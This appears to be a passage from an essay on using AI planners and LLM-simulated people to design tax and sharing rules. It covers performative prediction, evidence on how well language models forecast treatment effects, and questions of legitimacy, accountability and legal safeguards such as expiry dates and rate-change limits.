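Behavioural clones copy what people did without explaining why, so designers don't have to specify people's tastes. But the clones are trained only on how people acted under earlier rules. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the resulting paradox, in which designing a good rule requires good clones, but training good clones requires data from people acting under that rule.

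In the sharing game, suppose four players have 10 coins each and the referee always divides the fund equally, so the most anyone can receive from the fund in a round is 16 coins. A new rule might pay 25 coins to the most generous player. The old games contain no examples of how people react to such a payment, but clones trained on those games will still predict a reaction, and that prediction will look no different from their others.

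Koster and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting games under various rules. The HCMD-zero team went further and retrained its clones on new games after each change to the rule. The team could easily run seven cycles in an experiment, but with a real tax, each cycle would have to last until people had adjusted. If that took three years, seven cycles would take 21 years, and the economy would have changed for other reasons in the meantime.

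Several rules tuned on clones did well with new human players, so there is stronger evidence that they transfer to real people than there is for the AI Economist's tax. But those games were short, and under a permanent tax people would have years to hire an accountant, change jobs or copy what their neighbours do.

### A rule can survive retraining and still not be the best

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining a rule on fresh data until it stops changing may not find the best rule. They studied what they called performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts. A rule is performatively stable if it is the best response to the behaviour it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it gives the best result when each rule is judged on the behaviour it produces.

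Suppose a tax office chooses what share of 100 firms to audit. Each firm that cheats without being audited costs €10,000, and auditing a share $a$ of the firms costs €500,000 × $a^2$. If the office treats cheating as fixed, the cheapest audit rate equals the share of firms that cheat. But audits also deter. With no audits, 60 per cent of firms cheat, and this falls by half a point for each point added to the audit rate. The office retrains its rule every year:

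| Year | Audit rate | Firms that cheat | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% | €600,000 |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | €300,000 |
| 2 | 30% | 45% | €360,000 |
| 3 | 45% | 37.5% | €307,500 |
| Eventually | 40% | 40% | €320,000 |
| Best possible | 55% | 32.5% | €297,500 |

Retraining settles at an audit rate of 40 per cent, but the office would save money by auditing 55 per cent of firms, because more audits would deter more cheating. The data still appear to confirm the 40 per cent rule, since 40 per cent of firms cheat under it and auditing at that rate is the cheapest response to that much cheating. The office's first-year audit rate had also worked better, but the office abandoned it when cheating fell.

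Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable rule if behaviour responds weakly enough to the rule, and that the weaker the response, the closer the stable rule must be to the best one. In the one-worker tax, the response was strong, and a planner who ignored it ended up with a 100 per cent tax and no revenue.

The HCMD-zero planner does better than the tax office because it accounts for how its clones react during a game, though not for how people form new habits over many games. The team stopped because new versions no longer won many more votes. That is evidence that the rule was nearly stable, which is a weaker claim than that it was the best.

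### People who know they are training data

Real people may also change their behaviour to influence the next rule. Tacchetti and colleagues note that participants may do this if they know their behaviour will train a planner, and that the training is not guaranteed to withstand it.

Suppose a government tests a 50 per cent tax on 1,000 workers for a year, then uses the data to set a tax for the next ten years. Each worker can earn an extra 20,000 from overtime and keep 10,000 after tax. She needs 6,000 to make up for the effort, so refusing the overtime leaves her 4,000 worse off. If everyone refused, the government would conclude that the tax discourages work and lower it to 40 per cent. That would save each worker 2,000 a year in tax on her overtime, or 20,000 over ten years.

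If the planner's response is proportional to how many workers refuse, a worker acting alone gains only 20 for her sacrifice of 4,000. If 300 workers acted together, each would gain 6,000 for the same sacrifice, and they would break even at 200 workers. A trade association could make manipulation worthwhile with fewer than 200, since its members outside the trial would also benefit and could compensate the participants.

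Keeping the trial's purpose secret would make manipulation harder, but people may reasonably object to a government that collects data on them to set their taxes without telling them.

### Can language models predict responses to something new?

Language models learn from text about many past policies and theories of human behavior, so it is hard to know in advance which changes they can handle. Researchers have therefore compared the models' predictions with the results of real experiments.

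In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 pre-registered survey experiments with 105,165 US participants and 476 measured effects. They prompted GPT-4 to simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond to each experiment's materials, then compared the simulated answers across conditions to predict each effect. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

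A high correlation means the model ranked the effects well, but the predicted effects could still be the wrong size. If every predicted effect were twice the real one, the correlation would still be perfect. In the tax example above, a planner that used an elasticity of 0.8 when the real one was 0.4 would set a rate of 40 per cent instead of 57.

Language models that simulate people can overestimate or underestimate the size of an effect. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, cite earlier comparisons in which language models exaggerated effects. In Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, gpt-4o-mini predicted how often people would click on different versions of news headlines, and its raw predictions recovered only 39 per cent of the effect on real readers. A designer can't fix both errors by scaling all predictions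 up or down.

#### Realistic answers, wrong effects

Designers often check simulated people by comparing their answers with those of real people. Li and Ji found that this check is a poor test of whether a simulation gets the effect of a policy right. Suppose real people score 60 without a treatment and 62 with it, an effect of 2. A simulation that gives 58 and 66 is much closer to the real scores than one that gives 50 and 52, but it puts the effect at 8, while the second gets the effect exactly right.

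They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries took part and researchers tested 11 ways to influence views and behaviour on climate change. Three small language models answered as these participants, and Li and Ji compared them with ordinary regressions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average errors were:

| | Error in individual answers | Error in effect of treatment |
|---|---|---|
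| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The models' answers were almost as accurate as the regressions', but their errors about the treatments were twice as large. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10.

Choosing a prompt for realism could make estimates of treatment effects less accurate. Prompts that included answers from similar people produced the most realistic responses in all three models, but they also increased the error in the estimated treatment effect in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of what people would do, the error rose from 8.4 points to 44.2.

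Predictions of behaviour were worse than predictions of attitudes. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 among real participants, but between 0.39 and 0.75 in the GPT model's responses, depending on the prompt. The same error in a tax simulation would make a simulated entrepreneur who resents a tax work less, when a real one might complain and work just as hard. Li and Ji repeated the comparison on two more international experiments and again found no consistent link between how realistic the simulated responses were and how accurately they predicted effects. However, all the experiments concerned views on climate, and newer models may do better.

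#### Consistency and variety

A simulated population can also be consistent without resembling people. In *Calibrating the Instrument*, Degli Esposti (2026) simulated 120 residents of a fictional Italian town and showed them good and bad news about its water supply. Their trust in the town's institutions rose and fell in the intended order, and the simulation passed all seven of his tests. He presents this only as a check that the simulation works as designed. As evidence on agreement with real people, he cites a 2026 benchmark that tested how well ten models could reproduce twelve human studies. The models scored between about 0.26 and 0.50, and larger ones did not do clearly better.

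In *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, Madden (2025) argues that language models succeed by interpolating between patterns in their training text. This may be good enough for situations that people have written a lot about, but not for a tax that no country has tried. She also reports that simulated answers tend to vary too little, which can ruin a policy even if the average is right. Suppose real workers refuse overtime once the tax passes a personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly between 30 and 70 per cent. If every simulated worker has a limit of 50 per cent, the planner will set the tax at 49 per cent and expect everyone to work, but almost half of the real workers would refuse.

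#### Forecasts made before the results were public

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence. Vivalt gave language models the registered plans of economic studies and asked them to forecast the results without acting as participants. To prevent the models from recalling the answers, she used only studies whose findings became public after each model's training data ended. The models had no internet access, and she excluded papers if she found earlier disclosures of their results.

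The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome. To compare forecasts, Vivalt squared the errors and averaged them:

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect | 0.040 |

The model therefore cut the squared error by nearly half compared with predicting no effect. But its typical error, the square root of its squared error, was still about 0.15 standard deviations, almost three-quarters of the typical effect of 0.20 calculated the same way. Some of that error came from random noise in the studies.

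The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain 80 per cent of results. For five of the six models, the ranges contained between 75 and 83 per cent, and errors were generally larger where the ranges were wider. A planner could use such ranges to avoid rules with unpredictable effects.

The sample favours studies with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to forecast. Only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions drawn from the plans passed all the checks that matched them to published results. Most of the studies were randomised trials, in which some people receive a treatment while the economy around them stays much the same, but a national tax can change everyone's wages and prices. In the AI Economist's simulation, taxing the best builder made gatherers poorer. A trial that taxed only a few scattered builders could easily miss such an effect.

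A planner that uses forecasts to search for a rule will also tend to pick one whose benefits are overestimated. Suppose it compares 100 equally good tax schedules, using forecasts with independent errors of 0.12 standard deviations. The best-looking schedule will typically appear about 0.30 standard deviations better than average, although it is no better. This overestimate tends to grow as the planner compares more schedules. The forecasts' accuracy on studies that researchers chose for other reasons therefore overstates their accuracy on the rule the planner picks.

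### Does voting help?

Karten and colleagues claim that regular elections stabilise long-run outcomes and mitigate the Lucas critique, because the rules can change as the economy changes. Real elections can correct mistakes, since voters can replace a government whose tax discourages more work than it predicted. But voters do this after people have lived under the tax, so the election doesn't make the original prediction more reliable.

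Elections can even make prediction harder. If firms expect a new government to lower a tax next year, they may delay investments until then, so the effect of today's tax depends on what they think will replace it. Lucas used investment tax credits as an example of this. The workers in the LLM Economist choose only their weekly hours, so they have no investments to delay.

The simulated elections also offer little evidence of stability, because welfare in the larger run rose and fell with each new planner.

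### Tests that would count

A convincing test would use a real reform that hasn't taken effect yet. The designers would publish the simulator's forecast in advance, with a range of uncertainty, and name the data they will use to judge it. They would also publish simpler forecasts for comparison, such as a forecast of no change, an estimate based on earlier reforms, and economists' own predictions. Madden similarly recommends registering human comparisons in advance.

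Past reforms such as the Icelandic and Swiss tax holidays are no longer a fair test for language models, because the models may have been trained on the published results. Researchers need to test them on new reforms.

One correct forecast could be luck, so designers should test a simulator on several reforms. If it gives 80 per cent ranges for ten separate reforms, about eight of the results should fall inside them. Regions and cities change their taxes often enough to make this test feasible. Some of the reforms should be large, because success with small ones would not answer the Lucas critique. The designers should also forecast the response after a month, a year and several years, since people take time to adjust.

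A government could test whether a learned rule is better than a simple one by randomly assigning districts to one or the other. This would measure the actual effects of the rule the planner had picked, so the result would not depend on forecasts that may be too optimistic. But if firms moved between districts to avoid the learned tax, the trial would overstate the harm the tax would do nationally, where firms could not avoid it so easily.

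Researchers could test in the laboratory whether people can manipulate a rule's training. They would tell some groups that their choices will train the rule for later paid rounds, and train a rule on other groups without telling them. If the informed groups ended up with a rule that paid them more at other players' expense, the difference would measure how easily people can manipulate the training.

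## Who may let an AI write the rules, and who answers for them

A learned tax might pass such a trial and do exactly what its designers forecast, but that wouldn't give anyone the right to impose it. A rule is legitimate if the people subject to it have reason to accept it. Political theorists look for that reason in who had a say (input legitimacy), how they reached the decision (throughput legitimacy) and what it achieved (output legitimacy).

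In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher argues that results and procedure both matter. Judging only by results would allow a court to mistreat witnesses whenever this led to more accurate verdicts. A government could knowingly adopt a disastrous policy if all it had to do was let everyone take part.

### The case for judging rules by their results

The boldest argument for letting AI make rules is based on the results. In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) imagines a society that finds a box of unknown origin. People give it goals and limits, and it returns policies. Rigorous tests show that these policies serve the goals much better than those of human experts, but nobody can work out how the box arrives at them. Sætra asks whether the society should use it.

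Sætra's argument for using AI in this way has three steps: a society should settle its basic values and judge policies by them, it should adopt the policies that do best, and AI is better than people at finding those policies in some technical and economic matters. He cites the AI Economist as an early example of what might be possible, but he assumes the third step for the sake of argument and calls his paper "null and void" until that step comes true.

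The defence is stronger than it may sound, because Sætra compares machines with governments as they are. Few citizens help to write tax law today, and politicians already rely on officials whose reasoning they can't follow. A voter therefore loses little if she can't follow a network's reasoning either. She may even gain influence if politics becomes a debate about basic values, which is easier to join than a debate about tax brackets. Sætra also wants a human council to oversee the machines and a way to return to human decisions if the machines fail.

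The weak point in his argument is the division between values and technique. A planner needs a formula, and basic values don't determine one. Citizens who want both prosperity and equality could accept either of Zheng and colleagues' welfare functions, yet in the earlier example with three earners, the tax scored better than no tax under one function and worse under the other.

A tax is also harder to test than the box, because its effects take years to appear and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Most of the evidence would therefore come from simulations. Sætra also limits the comparison, pointing out that real systems reflect the values of the people who build them, many of whom work for profit-seeking companies.

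### Somebody still picks the objective

Koster and colleagues trained a network to win votes. They write that AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, therefore no longer have to choose an objective for each problem.

Nobody had to decide how much output a given reduction in inequality was worth, but the researchers still chose the game, the voters and the rival rule. They also trained the network on eight distributions of endowments and gave each the same weight. Training on a particular country's distribution might produce a different rule.

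Another choice is how to count the votes, which can change the winner. Suppose 55 people rank three rules A, B, C and 45 people rank them B, C, A. If everyone votes for a favourite, A wins by 55 to 45. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, B wins with 145 points to A's 110. Tacchetti and colleagues mention this second method, called the Borda count, as one way to combine people's preferences into an objective for a planner.

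#### When the majority gains by leaving someone out

Koster and colleagues accept that their method could favour a majority at the expense of a minority, the "tyranny of the majority". They argue that this is less of a problem when deciding how to share money, because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. For other questions, they say a designer could add protection for minorities to the objective, much as laws do, but they don't take a position on whether designers should. Somebody would then have to decide whom to protect and how strongly, the kind of choice that voting was supposed to remove.

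As one built-in safeguard, their network treats players the same whatever their position in the list, so it can't learn a rule such as never paying player 2. But it takes endowments as input. With the same design, the version trained on self-interested agents learned to neglect the richer player.

That rule did worse with real people because the richer player stopped contributing. Her protection came from having something that the others needed, and a poor minority would not have this. Consider two groups under the liberal egalitarian rule, with everyone contributing everything:

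| Endowments | Payout to each player | Payout to each of the other three if the odd one out gets nothing and leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| 10, 10, 10, 2 | 12.8 | 16 |

In the first group, the three poorer players lose by driving out the richer one, while in the second, the three richer players gain by driving out the poorest. Koster and colleagues report election results only for groups with one richer player or four equal ones, so those results don't show how a poor minority fares under a rule that wins votes.

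#### Votes without discussion

The voters in these elections were online workers in the UK and the US. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest choosing participants more carefully, or drawing them by lot, as courts draw jurors. They also concede that a system trained on votes offers only a limited version of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership.

Deliberation matters because it can change what people want, while a vote between two finished rules shows only that some people dislike one of them. The learned sharing rule, for example, paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their endowment. In a real community, some people might contribute little because they are caring for a sick relative. If they could explain this before the vote, others might support an exception.

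Koster and colleagues explicitly reject "AI government". They present their method as a way to discover rules that people might like, and leave elected representatives to decide whether to adopt them. According to the University of Oslo, Sætra warns against careless talk of "democratic" AI. The name Democratic AI can mislead in this way, since the experiment borrows only the vote from democracy.

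Letting AI propose rules while elected people decide has several advantages. A machine can search through far more rules than a committee can, a bad proposal does little harm if it is rejected, and voters still know whom to blame. But the elected people must be able to reject proposals. Danaher warns that a person who formally supervises a system may be poorly equipped to second-guess it. For example, a legislator who receives a single proposal the night before the vote, with a claim that it raises welfare by 12 per cent, has little practical control over the decision despite having the authority to make it.

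### What a taxpayer is owed

Danaher uses "algocracy" for systems in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in decisions. He mainly argues that decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. He treats privacy as a separate concern.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software stores each item wherever there is space. The workers know the purpose is to waste less space, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher thinks that knowing the purpose would not be enough if a public authority used such a system to coerce people. Citizens must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind a decision, though they don't need to understand every detail. Secrecy laws, machine learning that produces rules nobody wrote, and layers of software that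 interact all make this harder.

He doesn't conclude that governments should block these systems. Algorithms can help understaffed tax offices find evaders, and careful design might make them less biased than officials. He sees a trade-off in which better results may come with less understanding.

#### A readable rule with hidden reasons

A learned tax schedule is opaque in a different way from the warehouse. The AI Economist's schedule for one year is a list of seven rates that anyone can use to work out a tax bill, but Zheng and colleagues could not explain intuitively why those rates did best. A taxpayer who earns 100 coins can see that she pays a higher marginal rate than someone who earns 200, but she can't see why.

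If officials tell a taxpayer only that the computer found her rate works best, she has nothing to dispute. It would be better to lower her rate in the simulator, let the agents adjust, and report who gained and who lost. Zheng and colleagues did something similar when they showed that a higher rate on the best builder made gatherers poorer. The taxpayer or her lawyer could then ask whether high earners in her country buy as much from poor ones as they do in the simulation. Officials can give this kind of reason for each rate, even if nobody can explain the whole schedule intuitively.

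Governments also need to distinguish the reason for a rule from a plausible description of it. New Zealand's parliamentary drafting office has tested using AI to write first drafts of the notes that explain each clause of a bill, according to Tech Policy Press' *Governments Are Using AI to Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*. Such a note can describe what a clause does, but it can't explain why a planner chose a rate of 45 per cent unless someone has tested other rates.

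*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) challenges an earlier step in Danaher's argument. It argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to breaches of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have such obligations, so the standards for human rulers may not apply to them with the same force. But this offers little help to a government that adopts a learned tax, because its ministers and legislators do have those obligations, and buying software doesn't remove them.

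#### Is a simpler rule worth a lower score?

Finding a good rule is often harder than understanding one, so people may need a machine even if they can follow its reasoning. Sætra suggests they wouldn't, and he thinks people must accept a lack of understanding to get better decisions. But in the common-pool experiments, researchers studied a network and then wrote down a one-line formula that did about as well.

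The choice is harder when the simple rule scores clearly lower. Suppose replacing a simple tax with a learned one would add 3 units of welfare a year for ten years if the learned tax's simulator is right. If the simulator is wrong, the learned tax reduces welfare by 10 units a year until someone notices and restores the simple one. If the switch back takes five years, the learned tax raises expected welfare only when the chance of a wrong simulator is below 37.5 per cent. If it takes one year, the limit is 75 per cent.

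Explanations help people notice when a policy is failing. If officials have said that a rate is low so that builders will keep buying wood, a fall in wood sales is an early warning. Without that explanation, they might only see welfare fall and blame the weather or the world economy. When the simulated gain over a simple rule is smaller than the simulator's likely error, the simple rule is the better choice, since the gain may not exist.

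### Who answers when a learned rule does harm

An appeal won't help a taxpayer whose bill correctly follows a badly designed tax schedule. Suppose a government adopts an AI-designed schedule because simulated builders kept buying wood under it, but real builders stop buying and gatherers lose a fifth of their income.

| Decision | Who made it | What gatherers could do |
|---|---|---|
| What to maximise | Ministers | Vote them out |
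| How simulated people behave | Government modellers or a contractor | Demand an audit |
| Which trained schedule to recommend | The same modellers | Ask to see the others |
| Whether to pass the law | Legislators | Vote them out or challenge the law in court |
| How much each person owes | Tax office | Appeal, but the bills are correct |

The mistake was in how the simulated people behaved, and the public has little direct power over whoever made that mistake. Elections are a blunt remedy because they cover every issue at once, and gatherers may be too few to swing the result. Suing for damages is also difficult. US law, for example, bars most such claims over federal officials' policy judgments.

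Sætra suggests holding either the AI's producers or a human oversight council responsible. Making producers liable would encourage them to test their systems, and it makes sense if a contractor supplied faulty software or concealed a known error. It makes less sense if the government asked for the wrong thing and the software did it. A council could stop a bad rule, but it may also let politicians shift blame to members whom voters can't remove.

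The clearest arrangement is for the minister who proposes the rule to answer for all of it, including the simulator. Ministers already answer for forecasts that they didn't calculate themselves. This responsibility gives them a reason to demand audits before they propose a rule, while they can still drop it.

#### Hiding a choice in a parameter

A government could also use a simulator to avoid responsibility for a choice it had already made. Salesforce's outside assessors worried that a government might use the pandemic planner this way, and the Saez formula shows how easily it could happen.

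Suppose a finance ministry assumes an elasticity of 0.4 and counts an extra coin for high earners as worth 0.2 of a coin divided equally among everyone. With $a=1.5$, as before, the best rate for high earners is 57 per cent, but the minister wants 40. She has two ways to get it:

| | Value of a high earner's coin | Elasticity | Best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.4 | 57% |
| Change the value judgement | 0.6 | 0.4 | 40% |
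| Change the behavioural assumption | 0.2 | 0.8 | 40% |

If she lowers the rate by changing the value judgement, she has to defend giving more weight to people with high incomes, but she can present a change to the elasticity as a technical correction. People who see only the final rate can't tell which one she changed.

The minister could also choose among training runs. Suppose twenty runs produce tax schedules with nearly equal scores but top rates between 35 and 60 per cent. She could publish the one she preferred and truthfully say that an AI had designed it.

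### What people say they would accept

Surveys can't establish that a rule is legitimate, because people may accept an unjust rule or reject a fair one. But a government will struggle to collect a tax that most people regard as illegitimate.

Tencent Cloud's *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* summarises a preregistered online experiment in which Starke and Lünich studied 572 people's attitudes to decisions in the European Union. They compared decisions by EU politicians alone, which is the existing arrangement, with decisions by an AI system alone and by politicians and AI together. Respondents considered decisions by politicians alone the most democratic in terms of who had a say. They saw no difference in the quality of the process or the results between politicians deciding alone and politicians deciding with AI. They tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

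The lack of a difference doesn't prove that people consider the two arrangements equally good. If a third of the respondents judged each arrangement, the experiment would have missed a real gap of 0.2 standard deviations about half the time.

Surveys in two other countries had similar results. For *Democracy by Algorithm*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara surveyed 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan about AI in parliament. Respondents in both countries were cautious, but more willing to let AI help members of parliament than decide in their place. UK respondents were especially opposed to letting AI decide.

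A preregistered survey experiment on AI in tax, welfare and law enforcement suggests that public acceptance could be fragile. Gains in efficiency at first raised people's trust but reduced their sense of control. When the researchers pointed out risks of relying on AI, such as the difficulty of challenging its decisions, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. A government that advertised only the efficiency of an AI-designed tax might therefore win support but lose it after the first unexplained tax rise.

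These surveys support the middle view, in which AI proposes and people decide. But "AI with politicians" could mean a parliament that debates and rewrites proposals or one that approves every proposal within an hour, and people who accept the first might reject the second.

### What the law already requires

Most legal protection against automated decisions covers decisions about individuals, whereas a tax schedule applies to everyone. The EU's AI Act has this limitation. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Once the rules for such uses take effect, people seriously affected by these decisions will be able to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

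The list doesn't include designing a tax schedule. If a parliament passed seven learned rates as an ordinary law and clerks applied them, no AI system would be involved in anyone's bill, and the right to an explanation would not apply. A network that calculated each person's welfare payment, much as the referee did in the sharing game, would be far more likely to count as high-risk. EU data protection law also focuses on individuals, restricting decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

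The AI Act also bans some forms of social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour over time and then treats them badly, either in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. In a game, the network planner steered players away from those it had labelled uncooperative. A system that did the same in real life could come close to this kind of banned scoring.

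The duty to give reasons for a general rule depends on who makes it. EU treaties require the EU to state the reasons for its legal acts, though a broad account of the circumstances and aims is usually enough for a general measure. US federal agencies must explain how the facts support their choice, and courts expect them to explain the assumptions in any computer model they rely on. An agency would probably lose in court if its only explanation was that a neural network had given its rule the highest score.

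The US Congress has no legal duty to give reasons when it passes a tax law. Courts generally uphold the law if they can think of a rational basis for it, even if no legislator had that basis in mind. Congress is therefore the body most likely to adopt a tax designed by an AI and the one least required to explain it, so it is up to voters to demand any further reasons.

Many constitutions control who may adopt a tax. In England, the Bill of Rights of 1689 barred the Crown from raising money without Parliament's consent. If a constitution reserves taxation for the legislature, a law that let a network set the rates each year could face a challenge, but a law that itself listed the rates a network had learned for one year probably would not.

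Courts can also reject a system because they can't examine it. In 2020, a Dutch court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a system for detecting benefit fraud, violated the right to private life, partly because people could not adequately check how the system worked.

### Safeguards a legislature could demand

A legislature would have more control if it received several options and could see what each would do to different people. The earlier three-person economy can supply a small menu:

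| Tax | Low earner's money | Middle earner's money | High earner's money | Weighted utility | Equality times productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 360 | 720 | 120 | 600 |
| 25% | 142.5 | 277.5 | 480 | 142.5 | 562.5 |
| 50% | 130 | 190 | 280 | 130 | 450 |

A planner that maximised weighted utility would recommend 25 per cent from this menu, and one that maximised equality times productivity would recommend no tax. Legislators who saw only one recommendation would not know that a different objective leads to a different one. The menu also shows that everyone has less money at 50 per cent than at 25. The low earner might still prefer the higher tax because she would work less, and legislators would have to decide how much that should count. Officials can still mislead legislators by placing their favourite between two bad options, so legislators should be able to ask for new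 ones.

The government could publish the simulator, the data it can legally release, every training run and the rules it rejected, so that opposition parties and universities could test how much the elasticity or the welfare weights must change before another rule ranks higher. Outsiders sometimes find mistakes that officials miss. Tech Policy Press reports that in Estonia, an AI tool built by a member of the public found errors in legislation that let online casinos avoid tax.

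Secrecy is sometimes justified, because a firm that knew exactly how a tax office selected companies for audit could learn to avoid selection. In that case, an independent auditor could have full access and publish its conclusions. This argument for secrecy doesn't apply to tax rates, which people have to know to pay their taxes.

An expiry date would force a second decision after people had adjusted to the rule. The law could require designers to record their forecasts for revenue, working hours and low incomes at the start, and could make the tax schedule lapse after four years unless the legislature renewed it. The previous schedule would then return automatically, so nobody could win renewal by threatening to leave the country without an income tax. The period should not be too short, because firms might postpone investments until they knew the result of the vote.

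A legislature that let a network change the rates every year would also need to limit the total change. The law could let each rate move no more than 4 percentage points from the level that legislators last approved, and require a new vote before it went further. An annual limit alone would not be enough, because a network that could move each rate by 2 points a year could raise a 30 per cent rate to 50 per cent in ten years.
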